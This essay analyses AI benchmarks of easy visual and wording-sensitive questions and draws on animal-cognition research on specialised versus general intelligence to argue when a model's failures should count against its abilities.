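*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test by Google researchers made entirely of questions that people find easy. It has 544 questions, in groups of four close variants. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

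Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they could get a right answer in every group of questions. But when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants, they averaged only 86%, and the best of them scored 92%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

Much of the drop to 86% comes from requiring four right answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, will get all four right only 89% of the time. A person who had to count mugs hundreds of times would also make a mistake occasionally.

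The exam also can't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues started with questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, then kept those where a failure would look absurd. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it selects questions that are unusually hard for models.

These results are strongest as evidence against using the models unsupervised for work that has to be right every time. They are also evidence that the models have trouble with visual perception. Extra reasoning time helped much less on visual questions than on text, which suggests that the models often misread the image before they start reasoning. The visual errors are weak evidence about whether a model can reason about source code, which it receives as text. The other 27% may matter more for that, because the exam also includes tasks such as applying strict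 rules to symbols, which is a routine part of programming.

Other tests suggest that the visual weakness goes beyond occasional slips. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, and the best of eight models got 65.6% even when one right answer in three tries was enough. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows a photograph of a library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. The existing gaps have room for them, but three leading models each said on all three attempts that there wasn't enough space. Elorian presumably picked its examples to impress, but an error repeated by three models from different companies is much more like an optical illusion than a slip.

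Whether a model solves a problem can also depend on the wording. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), researchers gave 21 models school mathematics problems in several wordings. Of the problems the median model got wrong in the original wording, it got 64% right in at least one other wording and 28% right in most of the others. Of the problems it got right in the original wording, it got 18% wrong in at least one other. A single answer, right or wrong, can therefore mislead about what a model can do.

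### Birds that store food

Some birds hide seeds in autumn and find them again in winter, in far more places than most people could remember. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* treats this kind of spatial memory as a specialised ability with its own machinery in the brain. Natural selection could produce it because the same problem came back every year, and winter killed the birds that stored food badly. It couldn't produce a specialised ability for innovation in the same way, because an innovating animal is by definition dealing with a new problem.

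In a 2017 review of the evidence on general intelligence in animals, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik described specialised intelligence as "dedicated cognitive adaptations in response to recurrent fitness-relevant problems" (quoted in *Arthropod Intelligence?*). So one way to tell a specialised adaptation from general intelligence is to check whether the animal's ancestors repeatedly faced the problem, and then test the animal on a problem they never faced.

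Another way to test whether an ability is specialised is to give the same animals many different tasks. If it is, being good at it shouldn't predict much about performance on the rest. In *A Modular Mind?*, Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) analysed how seven primate species performed on 17 tasks covering memory, self-control and two kinds of reasoning about objects. Performance depended partly on the type of task and partly on the species, so specialised and general ability can coexist.

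When the evidence is thin, researchers' conclusions depend heavily on which explanation they assume at the start. One view is that they should assume general intelligence until they have strong evidence of a specialised adaptation. *Arthropod Intelligence?* suggests that it might be better to assume a specialised adaptation first, because general intelligence seems to need a large brain that uses a lot of energy. The paper is about jumping spiders, whose brains would fit on a pinhead, and which often behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a vertebrate.

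Crows are an awkward case for Descartes. They store food, but they also make tools and solve new puzzles, as even Hackaday acknowledges. If a crow's memory for where it stored food is a specialised adaptation, that memory is poor evidence of general intelligence. But it isn't evidence against general intelligence either, and solving new puzzles is evidence for it.

### When a failure should count

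A failure has a likelihood ratio just as a success does. Suppose a model has found a subtle flaw in a program, and you think the odds are 4 to 1 that it follows what code does instead of relying on how code looks. It then miscounts some mugs. If 30% of models that follow code would do that, and 35% of those that go by appearances, your odds fall only to about 3.4 to 1. Next, someone renames the variables in the program, which makes no difference to what it does, and the model misses the same flaw. If only 5% of models that follow code would miss it, against 60% of the others, that failure alone would take your odds from 4 to 1 down to 1 to 3. (The percentages are invented.)

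The small models that reported a flaw in the patched FreeBSD code made a mistake of this more damaging kind.

It isn't always obvious which ability a task tests. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute over letter puzzles. In these puzzles, if ABC becomes ABD, then IJK should become IJL. Language models did as well as people at them, but much worse when researchers scrambled the order of the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet also requires counting along the list to find the next letter, which those models did badly.

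Both explanations fit the failure, but they predict different results if the model no longer has to count, for example because it can write a short program to do the counting. If it then solves the puzzles, its problem was counting. If it still fails, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation looks better. Someone can test the mugs the same way, by describing the photograph in words and asking again.

A failure that disappears when the obstacle is removed is only a blind spot, and it should hardly affect our confidence in the system's other abilities. But if a model needed special help with pictures, counting, unusual wordings and everything else its training didn't cover, it would have a narrow range, even if each failure could be explained by a particular obstacle. And anyone using the model to read the dials in a power station has to allow for the one in thirty that it gets wrong, whatever the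 explanation.
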